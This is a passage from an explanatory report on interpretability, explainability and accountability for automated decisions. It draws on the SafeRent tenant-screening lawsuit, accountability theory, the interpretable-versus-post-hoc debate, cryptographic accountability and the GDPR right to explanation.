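# Interpretability and explainability of decision-making models, and accountability for automated decisions

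## What is an automated decision, and who answers for it?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that a computer system makes, or determines in practice, without meaningful human judgement. Landlords, lenders, employers, hospitals and criminal courts all use systems that can produce such decisions, often by scoring each person. Interpretability research tries to make the results understandable by building models that people can read directly, while explainability research tries to explain models that people cannot read. Both matter for accountability because a person who loses out from a decision usually wants someone to answer for it, which is hard to do when nobody understands the decision.

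### From a tenant's records to a refusal

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, learned by email that she would not get the apartment she had applied for. The management company, Metropolitan Management Group, screened applicants with a product from a firm now called SafeRent Solutions. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), Louis scored 324 and needed at least 443. The 11-page screening report recommended "DECLINE" and did not explain how the score was calculated.

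Most of what is public about the steps in between comes from the lawsuit that followed. The steps are allegations from Louis and her co-plaintiffs' *Amended complaint* (2022), and SafeRent admitted no fault when it later settled.

The process started with credit-bureau records, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. A developer uses data like these to define features, the measurable quantities that the model takes as inputs, such as the number of overdue accounts. The choice of features determines what can affect the score. Louis's score did not account for her housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent.

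A model then turns the features into a score. SafeRent's marketing material described its model as "rules-based" and said that each factor's weight reflected how well it predicted "lease performance". Scores ran from 200 to 800. The last step compares the score with a threshold, which the landlord chooses in consultation with SafeRent. The plaintiffs give the example of a landlord who accepts anyone at 500 or above, accepts those between 450 and 499 with conditions (commonly a larger deposit), and rejects everyone lower. In symbols, the model *f* turns the features *x* into a score *s* = *f*(*x*), and a landlord with a single threshold *t* accepts when *s* ≥ *t*. Louis fell 119 points short and was refused.

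Metropolitan told Louis by email that the "third party service" had refused her. She sent references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, but the company replied that it took no appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening" (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). Yet the screening report indicated that the management company had set the threshold itself. SafeRent argued in court that it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. Each firm blamed the other, and each was partly right. A minimum of 320 would have let Louis in with the same score, and a model that counted the voucher might have put her above 443.

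The federal judge in the case, Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, let the housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent go ahead. At that stage a judge must take the alleged facts as true. On those facts, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone determined how to calculate scores, and landlords could neither see nor change the formula. Kelley also noted that a Connecticut court, after a full trial over another of the company's screening products, had just found too little evidence that the company made housing unavailable. Who decides seems to be a question of fact about each product and each customer, which a description of the software alone cannot settle.

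The case of the second named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, shows why. A different landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score, but she appealed with the help of a local advocacy group and got the apartment. By the definition above, Louis received an automated decision, while Douglas received something closer to advice, at least once a person looked at her appeal. It is hard to know which is more common. TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024), a survey that included 400 California landlords, found that almost two-thirds received screening reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation, and that landlords often relied more heavily on the score alone. The sample is modest and covers only one state, but it suggests that Louis's experience was not an isolated case.

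### Two kinds of opacity

Neither Louis nor her would-be landlord could see how the score worked. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons why a model can be opaque. It may be too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be proprietary and kept secret by its owner. Some models are opaque for both reasons.

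Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but public model uses and what form it takes, and they can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to feed test cases to a simple but secret one. Rudin's example of a secret model that is probably not complicated is COMPAS, which American courts use in bail and parole decisions to score the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin also points out that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, so its owner has a reason to make it more complicated than it needs to be.

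SafeRent named the kinds of data its score used but kept the weights and specific sources secret. The plaintiffs quote an email about rejected applicants from one property that used the score: "We do not know why they were denied". The label "rules-based" suggests a formula that a person could follow on paper, but no outsider could check whether the score worked that way.

Disclosing a model ends its secrecy but does little to make a complex model understandable. A reader who receives a neural network's millions of parameters still won't understand how it reaches its decisions. People more often overlook that a model simple enough for anyone to read helps only its owner while the owner keeps it secret. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes how disclosure can also create opacity by giving too much information or the wrong kind, whether the discloser means to obscure or hasn't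 considered what the recipient needs. Eleven pages that don't explain the score seem to be an example.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, is the usual source for a strict definition of accountability. Bovens, writing about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. People often use the word more loosely, to praise good conduct.

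The two most important parts of this definition are the possibility of consequences and the specific forum. Some scholars would leave out the possibility of consequences because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very effective at getting redress. The specific forum matters because a company that publishes its formula is transparent, but it is not yet accountable if nobody in particular has the standing to question it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, also treats accountability as separate from transparency and explainability, and adds that the forum needs standards to judge the conduct against.

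Much of the accountability relation was missing in Louis's case. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that suffering harm from blameworthy conduct is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. On that view, Louis was owed answers if the refusal was wrongful. She received a number, questioned the decision by sending references, and was turned away. She could impose no consequences herself. She could hold anyone to account only once a court could compel a response, and consequences came three and a half years after the refusal. SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants who use vouchers. Any new score for them will need independent validation. The parties settled before any court had decided whether the score discriminated.

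Kun (2025) asks in *Can AI be Accountable?* whether the software itself could be the actor, applies much the same three tests (a forum can request information, discuss it and sanction), and concludes that too much of today's AI fails them. It seems fairly clear that the software behind a tenant score can't be the actor, because a formula has nothing to lose. A sanction has to fall on a person or an organisation, and an email that blames "the third party service" leaves the applicant with nobody to question.

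Bovens uses "the problem of many hands" to describe cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. One remedy is to hold the organisation as a whole to account and let it assign blame internally. That works for a ministry, but an automated decision often passes through several separate firms. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists developers, data providers, model providers, deploying organisations and field users among those who share responsibility. Outsiders must then still work out which organisation to hold to account.

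### What the different forums need

The related problem of many eyes is that different forums want different information and apply different criteria, so an explanation that satisfies one can be useless to another. Four forums matter most for automated decisions.

- The person affected needs grounds to contest the decision: which records the system used, what counted against her, and what would have changed the result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* sets a sensible bar, that an explanation should carry enough information to verify it and to support an objection. "324, minimum 443" does not come close. What the law obliges a company to tell her is a separate matter and varies by country.
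- A regulator needs evidence that the system complies with a standard, usually across thousands of decisions. The reasons for one refusal cannot show whether Black and Hispanic applicants score lower as a group, which was the heart of the plaintiffs' complaint. Such evidence often comes from an audit, an independent examination of a system against a stated standard. As Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out, an auditor with good documentation, data and logs can examine even a system that nobody can explain. Regulators are not the only users of audits: Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, notes that technology providers use them to reduce their own risks.
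- A developer needs to find faults, which means tracing a bad outcome back to the step that caused it. The cause could be a wrong eviction record, a missing feature, a badly estimated weight or a threshold in the wrong place, and each has a different repair. This takes a level of detail that would swamp a tenant. Developers are more often the actor than the forum, but inside a company they do both jobs, since they question each other's work and answer to their managers.
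- A court needs facts it can test. It has to establish what the system computed in this case, from these inputs, in a way that the other side can challenge. That depends on records from the time of the decision. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that without the right data nobody can compute an explanation afterwards. Under Bovens's model, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes, any kind of record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum.

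### When one decision leads to the next

Louis's score was a single prediction from one set of inputs. Other systems decide repeatedly about the same case. For example, a hypothetical patient in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a system sets the patient's doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

At each decision the state is the information the system has about the patient, such as blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. The action is the pair of doses. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what follows, for example +1 if the patient leaves intensive care alive, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step before that. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state; the usual notation is π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*.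 Three days of treatment contain 18 decisions, and the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory:

*s*₀, *a*₀, *r*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *r*₂, …, *s*₁₇, *a*₁₇, *r*₁₈, *s*₁₈

The return is the total reward along the trajectory. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γ¹⁷*r*₁₈

With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, for a patient who leaves alive after 18 decisions, and 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, for one who leaves alive after six. A policy that maximises the expected return will therefore favour quick recoveries, all else equal. Anything the reward leaves out, such as lasting kidney damage, won't count towards the return, much as the voucher didn't count towards the tenant score.

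The fluid a patient receives at eight o'clock changes the blood pressure that the system uses as input at noon, so each decision partly determines the conditions for the next. A dose that looks strange at noon may be a reasonable response to the effects of a poor dose at eight. It is also possible for the noon dose to look fine but rule out a better treatment at four.

This makes it harder to say who answers for a decision. If a family asks about the noon dose, the explanation may need to include what happened that morning and the reward, which someone chose long before the patient arrived. If a doctor overrode the system at eight, the patient's state at noon also results partly from the doctor's decision.

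### Two words with unsettled meanings

In this report, "interpretability" means that a person can read and follow how a model works. "Explainability" means that a separate method can account for the model's decisions. The score would have been interpretable if SafeRent had published a table of points that Louis could add up herself. If SafeRent had instead kept the formula and run a second program to list the factors that lowered her score, it would have offered an explanation after the fact, which researchers call post-hoc.

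Rudin's usage is close to this. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or faithful to domain knowledge, and an "explanation" is usually a separate model that imitates most of what an opaque model does. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" much more widely, for any question about how a model works or reached an output, so it includes post-hoc methods. Verma and colleagues use "explainability" to mean making technical and decision-making processes visible and understandable to people, whether or not the method is separate from the model. Mittelstadt says the field has no broadly agreed definitions. Some of the disagreement is only about labels, but some is about whether a separate account of an opaque model counts as an explanation.

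## How do interpretability and explainability research differ?

Suppose a company wants to replace its opaque tenant score with either a points table or a more complicated model plus a separate program to explain it. An applicant might receive much the same list of reasons either way. With the points table, the list is the calculation itself, whereas the separate program produces a description of the model's calculation, which can be wrong.

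### One search or two

The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let *F* be all the models the company could train, and *R* the much smaller set within *F* that people can read. *L*(*h*) is the error that a model *h* makes on past tenants. Interpretability research looks for one model, *m*:

*m* = arg min *L*(*h*), over all *h* in *R*

Explainability research often involves two searches, one for an accurate model *f* and another for a readable explanation *g*:

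*f* = arg min *L*(*h*), over all *h* in *F*

*g* = arg min *D*(*h*, *f*), over all *h* in *R*

Here *D* measures how much *h* disagrees with *f*. The models *m* and *g* can look alike (both might be short decision trees), but *m* is chosen for accuracy about tenants, while *g* is chosen for agreement with *f*. One of Rudin's main objections is that any explanation that leaves *f* necessary must be wrong somewhere, because if *g* agreed with *f* in every case, the company could use *g* alone.

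That argument holds for explanations that are themselves models, but many explanations are not. A counterfactual such as "with two fewer overdue accounts you would have passed" makes no predictions about other applicants, and it can be entirely true of *f* while leaving out most of what *f* does.

The table gives the typical case for each line of research. There are exceptions to nearly every cell.

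| | Interpretability research | Explainability research |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A model that is its own explanation | A useful account of a model that people cannot read |
| Object studied | The form of the model | The match between account and model, and between account and reader |
| Place in development | Before and during training | After training, sometimes after deployment |
| Intended user | Someone who must work with or check the whole model, such as a judge or an auditor | Often someone facing a single output, or a developer looking for a fault |
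| Test of success | A person can follow the calculation, and the model predicts well | The account is faithful to the model and helps the reader |
| Typical failure | The model grows too large to follow, or its inputs mean nothing to the reader | The account is convincing but false |

The stage of development at which each field works has the most practical consequences. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, points out that a post-hoc method can explain a model after something has gone wrong, which is when a court is likely to ask for an explanation. Such a method also does not affect the model's performance, and it suits industries such as banking that already check models after building them. After deployment, an interpretability researcher can only propose a different model.

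Neither line of research has an agreed standard for when a result is good enough. A common test for readable models is simulatability, which Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as the ability to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though human limits keep the range of sensible answers fairly narrow. For explanations, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed fifteen surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* and found eleven measurable criteria, each concerning the model, the explanation or the user. None of the surveys gave a threshold for an acceptable result, so a researcher can show that one method beats another without showing that either is adequate.

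Another difficulty for explainability research is that a false explanation can still pass a test of whether it helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their own performance would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, and that researchers have to measure faithfulness separately.

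### What the words mean to different authors

Researchers disagree about what to call these activities. Rudin, who makes the sharpest distinction, argues that a second model that approximates an opaque one does not explain it, and she would prefer that people call its output "summary statistics" or "trends". She is less strict about interpretability, which she thinks depends too much on the domain to have a single definition. She describes a spectrum from models that let a person see how their variables work together to models with one light constraint, such as a score that must rise when a given input rises.

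Lipton uses "interpretability" for both transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. He notes that the division is "not absolute", since researchers use some techniques after training to find out what a model's parameters do. He also points out that if only transparency counted, a human landlord would not be interpretable either, because people explain their decisions in words without access to the workings of their brains, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

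*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, uses interpretability and explainability interchangeably to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining decisions is one way to improve that understanding, and making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place is another. This report's use of "explainability" is therefore closer to Miller's use of "explanation". Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system made it.

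Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend using "interpretability" to cover both concepts. They base this on dictionary definitions, from which they conclude that "to interpret" includes explaining and adds a concern for how the listener will understand. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguish the two terms. They use "interpretability" for describing a system in terms that people understand, and "completeness" for describing it accurately enough to anticipate its behaviour. An explainable model needs both, so a model can be interpretable without being explainable.

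Rudin treats "interpretable" as a higher standard than "explainable", while Gilpin and colleagues treat it as a lower one. Recent work has not resolved this disagreement. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish the two terms, then say they will use them interchangeably, as is common in the literature. Jacovi and Goldberg do the same in a footnote.

This matters mainly because people other than researchers use the words. If a public body required its suppliers to use "an interpretable model", one bidder could offer a points table and another a neural network with an explanation program, and both could cite respectable authors in support. Lipton advises researchers to state a specific definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability, and this seems even more important for people who write contracts and standards.

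### Can each line repair the other's faults?

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes "two schools of thought" that treat their methods as substitutes. Someone who can explain an opaque model sees no need for a readable one, and someone with a readable model ignores explanation tools. Leblanc argues that this is a mistake because each approach makes up for the other's weaknesses.

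The weaknesses of readable models are easier to overlook. Leblanc gives the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look completely different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. A person who understands the line still can't tell which data set it came from. A readable model also doesn't show which training examples influenced it most, or the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Reading the model isn't enough to establish that it is fair, either. An auditor might see that a tenant score doesn't use race, but other inputs can carry information about race, and checking whether they do requires statistics on many applicants.

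Explanations of opaque models have a different weakness, because the reader has to trust them. Nobody can check an explanation by reading the model, so the usual check is another explanation, which the reader also has to trust. The person giving the explanation may also have an interest in making it look good.

The solution is to explain models that are already readable. For example, suppose a points table requires 450 points, an applicant has 430, and each overdue account subtracts 15. An explanation program shows that clearing two accounts would be enough. She can check this against the table, since clearing one account would bring her to 445 points and clearing two would bring her to 460. She doesn't have to work through the whole table or take the explanation on trust. Madsen and colleagues see a benefit for researchers too, because agreement between a post-hoc method and a model's built-in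 explanation is some evidence in favour of both.

This is a good argument for using explanation tools on readable models, but it offers little to people who believe their problem requires an opaque one. Adding explanations to a neural network does not make the network readable, so the reader still has nothing to check the explanations against. The repair therefore depends on a readable model being available, and Rudin could accept nearly all of it.

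### Readability as a claim to be tested

Jacovi and Goldberg challenge the division for a different reason. They argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified, and that the model's built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that gives each word of a text a weight that controls how much the word contributes to later calculations. The weights are part of the model, and some researchers took them as a ready-made explanation of which words mattered. Others then trained networks that made the same predictions with different attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg report that this work cast doubt on whether attention is a faithful explanation, and Madsen and colleagues describe the findings that followed as contradictory. One possible test of faithfulness is erasure, in which a researcher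 deletes the words the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes.

A points table passes such a test trivially, because removing an item changes the sum by exactly the number printed beside it. The warning matters more for models that are only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues mention networks that answer a question about a passage by first producing a short plan, such as finding the relevant items, filtering them and taking the largest number. Anyone can read the plan, but how the network produced it may remain obscure. A company could truthfully call such a model interpretable without disclosing that the readable part starts only with the plan.

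A model from a supposedly readable family isn't necessarily easy to understand either. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The weights in a linear model can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

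Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with Rudin about how faithful an explanation has to be. Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases, nobody can trust it for the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg think such strict faithfulness is practically unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it, perhaps for particular tasks or kinds of input. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of reader. A developer looking for common faults can make good use of an explanation that is right nine times out of ten. The same explanation doesn't help a tenant contesting a single decision unless someone can tell her whether it is right in her case.

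### The surrogate tree

A surrogate model is a simple model, often a small decision tree, trained to imitate an opaque one. Such a tree is hard to assign to either field. It is as readable as any other decision tree, which would place it in interpretability research, but it is also a post-hoc account of another model, which is what explainability research produces.

Suppose a decision tree agrees with a neural network on 900 of 1,000 applicants. If a company uses the network to make the decisions and the tree to explain them, 100 people receive reasons for a result the network did not reach. If the company replaces the network with the tree, all 1,000 people receive the true reasons, but 100 of them get a different decision. Whether the same tree gives the true reasons therefore depends on which model makes the decisions, and a person can't tell that from a printout of the tree.

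Published classifications show that this distinction is hard to apply. Puiutta and Veith sort methods into intrinsic ones, which constrain the model itself, and post-hoc ones. One method trains a network and then searches for a short computer program that behaves as much like the network as possible. They classify this method as intrinsic, but they classify soft decision trees, which can also learn from a trained network, as post-hoc. The two classifications are consistent if the program then makes the decisions and the tree only describes how the network makes them. This is the right way to sort methods, at least for accountability, because an actor has to answer for the model that made the decision.

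### Mechanistic interpretability

A third line of research, mechanistic interpretability, fits neither description well. It tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They classify it as post-hoc, since the network already exists, and model-specific, since the researcher must open that particular network. But it does not need a separate model to imitate the network. It shares interpretability researchers' aim of letting people understand a model's own workings, and applies that aim to models that were not designed to be understood.

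Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model predicts "B". In a well-known result, researchers found pairs of components, called induction heads, that together search for an earlier "A" and attend to whatever came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use this example to show both the achievement and its limits. The heads explain one intermediate step, but not how the model recognises a repeating pattern or turns the result into a final prediction. Explaining why a large network refused a particular tenant would require identifying many such steps and testing each one, typically by altering a component and observing the effect.

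Saphra and Wiegreffe are mainly interested in the name, for which they find four meanings:

- In the narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" research finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that produce its output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any study of a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever a particular community of researchers produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

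The cultural meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" come from the field's history. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in work published in 2020 on image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output and which were losing credibility. When the community that grew around this work moved on to language models, it found that researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of these models for years. The newcomers often came from outside that discipline, and many had taken up the subject because they feared that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong or talked on chat servers. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave the field millions in grants.

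The established researchers complained, often on social media, that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. One of them, Jacob Andreas, suggested that mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability mainly in the authors' social network. Many established researchers later adopted the "mechanistic" label anyway, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to students, funding and attention. By their account, the two groups used largely the same methods but differed in where they published, whom they read and why they cared. Of the communities discussed here, this is the clearest case of one that did not form around its methods.

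### Do the researchers read each other?

People who build readable models and people who explain opaque ones might be similarly divided. If they form separate communities, they should cite each other less. The best-known attempt to check this is a 2018 study by Abdul and colleagues, which Gilpin and colleagues describe. Abdul's team searched for papers with terms such as "interpretable", "explainable", "transparency" and "black box", and kept 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. The citation network of these papers contained 28 significant clusters and nine distinct research communities.

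One of the nine communities, "interpretable ML and classifier explainers", included both readable models and post-hoc explanations of classifiers. Research on algorithmic fairness, accountability, transparency and policy formed another community, and psychological theories of explanation formed another. This counts against the idea that interpretability and explainability are separate communities, and suggests that both were further from accountability research than from each other. However, the data stop before most of the field's growth and before Rudin's attack on post-hoc explanation could have divided researchers.

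Later work finds divisions, but not clearly along this line. In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) traced how groups of explainable-AI papers formed and changed from year to year, and looked for pairs of groups that cited each other much less than the similarity of their content would predict. They found significant gaps of this kind, some application areas that were almost isolated, and limited use of the research that supposedly forms the field's foundation. Miller had similarly complained years earlier that explainable-AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations and rarely cited the social science.

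Counting words is even less reliable than counting citations. Leblanc compared how often "interpretable" and "explainable", with their variants, appeared in computer-science preprints, and saw signs that researchers were neglecting readable models. But Leblanc also concedes that many papers say "interpretability" when they mean explainability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications on "interpretable machine learning" in one database for 2024, up from four in 2014, but such a search cannot separate interpretability from explainability research either. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, explain that papers with a shared vocabulary can cite different works, and papers with shared references can cover different subjects. A map of the field based only on vocabulary or only on references will miss these differences.

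The institutional evidence is also mixed. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from the papers of two leading language-processing conferences. Both conferences have had a dedicated track for interpretability and analysis since 2020. Because these tracks are defined by subject, researchers can meet there whichever approach they prefer.

### Why they are still two traditions

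Interpretability and explainability research are better described as two traditions than as two sets of tools, because their researchers make different assumptions about what can change when a model is hard to understand. The two groups share journals, vocabulary and many references, and tools such as the surrogate tree move freely between them.

Explainability researchers usually start with a model that someone has already trained because it predicts well, and they try to make it understandable without making it worse. If an explanation turns out to be unfaithful to the model, they naturally look for a better explanation method. Miller traces this approach back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules and had to justify their advice. The approach is also practical. Madsen and colleagues note that designing a readable model is difficult, depends heavily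 on the task and rarely happens in industry, whereas one good post-hoc method can serve many models.

An interpretability researcher who found the same unfaithful explanation would be more likely to blame the model and replace it. Rudin came to this view partly through a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where interpretable models helped her team find errors in the data. She complains that universities now train researchers in deep learning but not in building interpretable models, and that standard software offers little help with building them. Such differences in training and tools can sustain separate research traditions even when researchers read each other's papers.

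The traditions also place the burden of proof differently. Rudin wants a company that uses an opaque model for a serious decision to show that no readable model would do, and says she has not yet seen a case where an opaque one was necessary. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason, since a demand for readable models may reflect an institution's bias against new methods. His example is medicine, where a transparent model might win doctors' trust sooner but do less for patients in the long run. Which of them is right in a given case depends largely on how much less accurate the readable model is, which a company can't know without trying to build one.

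## Which works have shaped the explanation of automated decisions?

Explainability researchers mostly cite other computer scientists. When they cite a legal work, it is often the same article, which proposes a way to hold a company accountable without explaining its decisions. Other legal scholars argued about explanation, mainly in a dispute over a European regulation. That dispute led to the counterfactual, one of the best-known ways of explaining a decision.

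### What the citation counts show

Jacovi (2023) provides the most useful measurements in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, which covers 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. The computer scientists in this collection cite computer-science works a very large number of times. The paper that introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, receives the largest share of these citations, at 1.4%. The paper that introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, is second, at 1.0%.

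Eight of the ten most cited works present methods for explaining or visualising an already trained model. The other two are Miller's review of the social science of explanation and a paper on evaluation by Doshi-Velez and Kim. The list includes neither a method for building a readable model nor Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation. These omissions may be partly due to how the database labels papers. For example, the lasso, which fits a linear model while dropping many of its inputs, is the second most cited mathematics work among the collection's mathematics papers.

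The figures for law are more lopsided. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article, accounts for 44.4% of computer scientists' citations to law, and the runners-up account for 7.4% each. But the published percentages (44.4, 7.4, 3.7 and 1.9) would fit counts of 24, 4, 2 and 1 out of a total of 54 citations. If the total was about that small, a handful of new papers could change the ranking below first place. The labels are also unreliable here, since the database files one well-known article about European law under mathematics and another under economics. Jacovi also warns that the collection favours computer science and influential papers. The exact share therefore means little, but it seems safe to conclude that computer scientists cited little law and cited one article far more than any other.

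Later counts confirm that LIME and SHAP lead, but they don't update the figure for law. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab et al., 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. SHAP now seems to be the more popular tool. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that, of 181 business papers that used either method, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanations to make scientific discoveries, and 39 of them used SHAP.

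The closest thing to a newer map of the whole field is a study by Aria and colleagues, which grouped articles published from 2017 to 2025 by the references they share. One of the 22 groups centers on references to LIME and SHAP. The largest centers on references to surveys and conceptual papers, and none centers on references to law. But the study covers only articles with "explainable AI" or a similar term in the title, which probably leaves out much legal writing, and it reports groups rather than citation counts. No later count of citations to law seems to exist.

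### Proving that a company followed its rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues challenge the common view that transparency makes automated decisions accountable. Publishing a machine-learning system's source code reveals how the system learns, but not the rule it has learned from the data. Even if a company publishes the rule, a rejected applicant can wonder whether the company used it in her case.

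Their first goal is procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker applies an announced set of rules consistently in every case. The decision-maker must fix the rules before knowing whom they will affect. Each decision must be reproducible, and nobody with an interest in the result may control any random inputs.

Two cryptographic tools make it possible to check this while the rule stays secret. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The company puts a file through a calculation that produces a short string (the commitment) and a separate opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the company cannot in practice find a different file that fits it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard teaching example, two millionaires use one to find out who is richer, and neither learns how much the other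 has.

Suppose a tenant-screening company has a secret formula *f*. It could proceed as follows.

1. Before it sees any applicants, the company computes a commitment *A* to the formula and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When a tenant applies, the company computes a commitment *B* to her records *x* and a commitment *C* to her score *s*.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that *s* = *f*(*x*), where *f*, *x* and *s* are the contents of *A*, *B* and *C*.
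4. The tenant, or an expert helping her, checks the proof. They also check that other applicants' decisions refer to the same *A*, which shows that the company used one formula for all of them.
5. If she sues, a court can order the company to hand over the formula, the records and the opening keys, and check that they match the published strings.

A company could still publish a meaningless string or claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that the company had misbehaved, though not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest the court could assume the worst, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The company can also prove selected facts about the formula, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

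Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Programming errors produced wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners, and people in winners' home countries may punish them as supposed collaborators. Publishing everything about the lottery wouldn't solve these problems, because applicants want privacy and the software draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, so nobody can repeat the draw. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, which the State Department could not choose alone. They admit that the department might still add fictitious entries and give a winning one to a favourite. Preventing that requires further techniques, which researchers have developed for secure voting.

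The tenant in the example never learns why she scored badly, but the method still contributes to accountability because a court could use the commitments to confirm, even years later, which formula the company had used. The company would still have to justify that formula. The method is most useful to a court or regulator that can order the company to reveal what it committed to, and much less useful to an applicant on her own. The proof also doesn't test whether the records the company committed to are accurate, so a mistaken eviction record would pass unless somebody noticed it.

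Kroll and colleagues write that each lottery applicant could be sure the decision was "fully explainable", by which they seem to mean that someone could reproduce and check it. Explainability researchers usually mean something different by the term. Citation counts don't show how many computer scientists took up the article's proposal and how many cited it only for the general problem. Some cryptographers did pursue the idea. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses similar tools to let the public audit government access to encrypted data, even when the rules for granting access are secret.

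### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect two years later. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

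Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, concluded that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Companies could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater. Goodman and Flaxman argued that an adequate explanation must at least describe how the inputs relate to the predictions. A reader should be able to tell which inputs matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They saw little hope of explaining the weights in a deep neural network, but thought it promising to measure each input's influence from outside the model.

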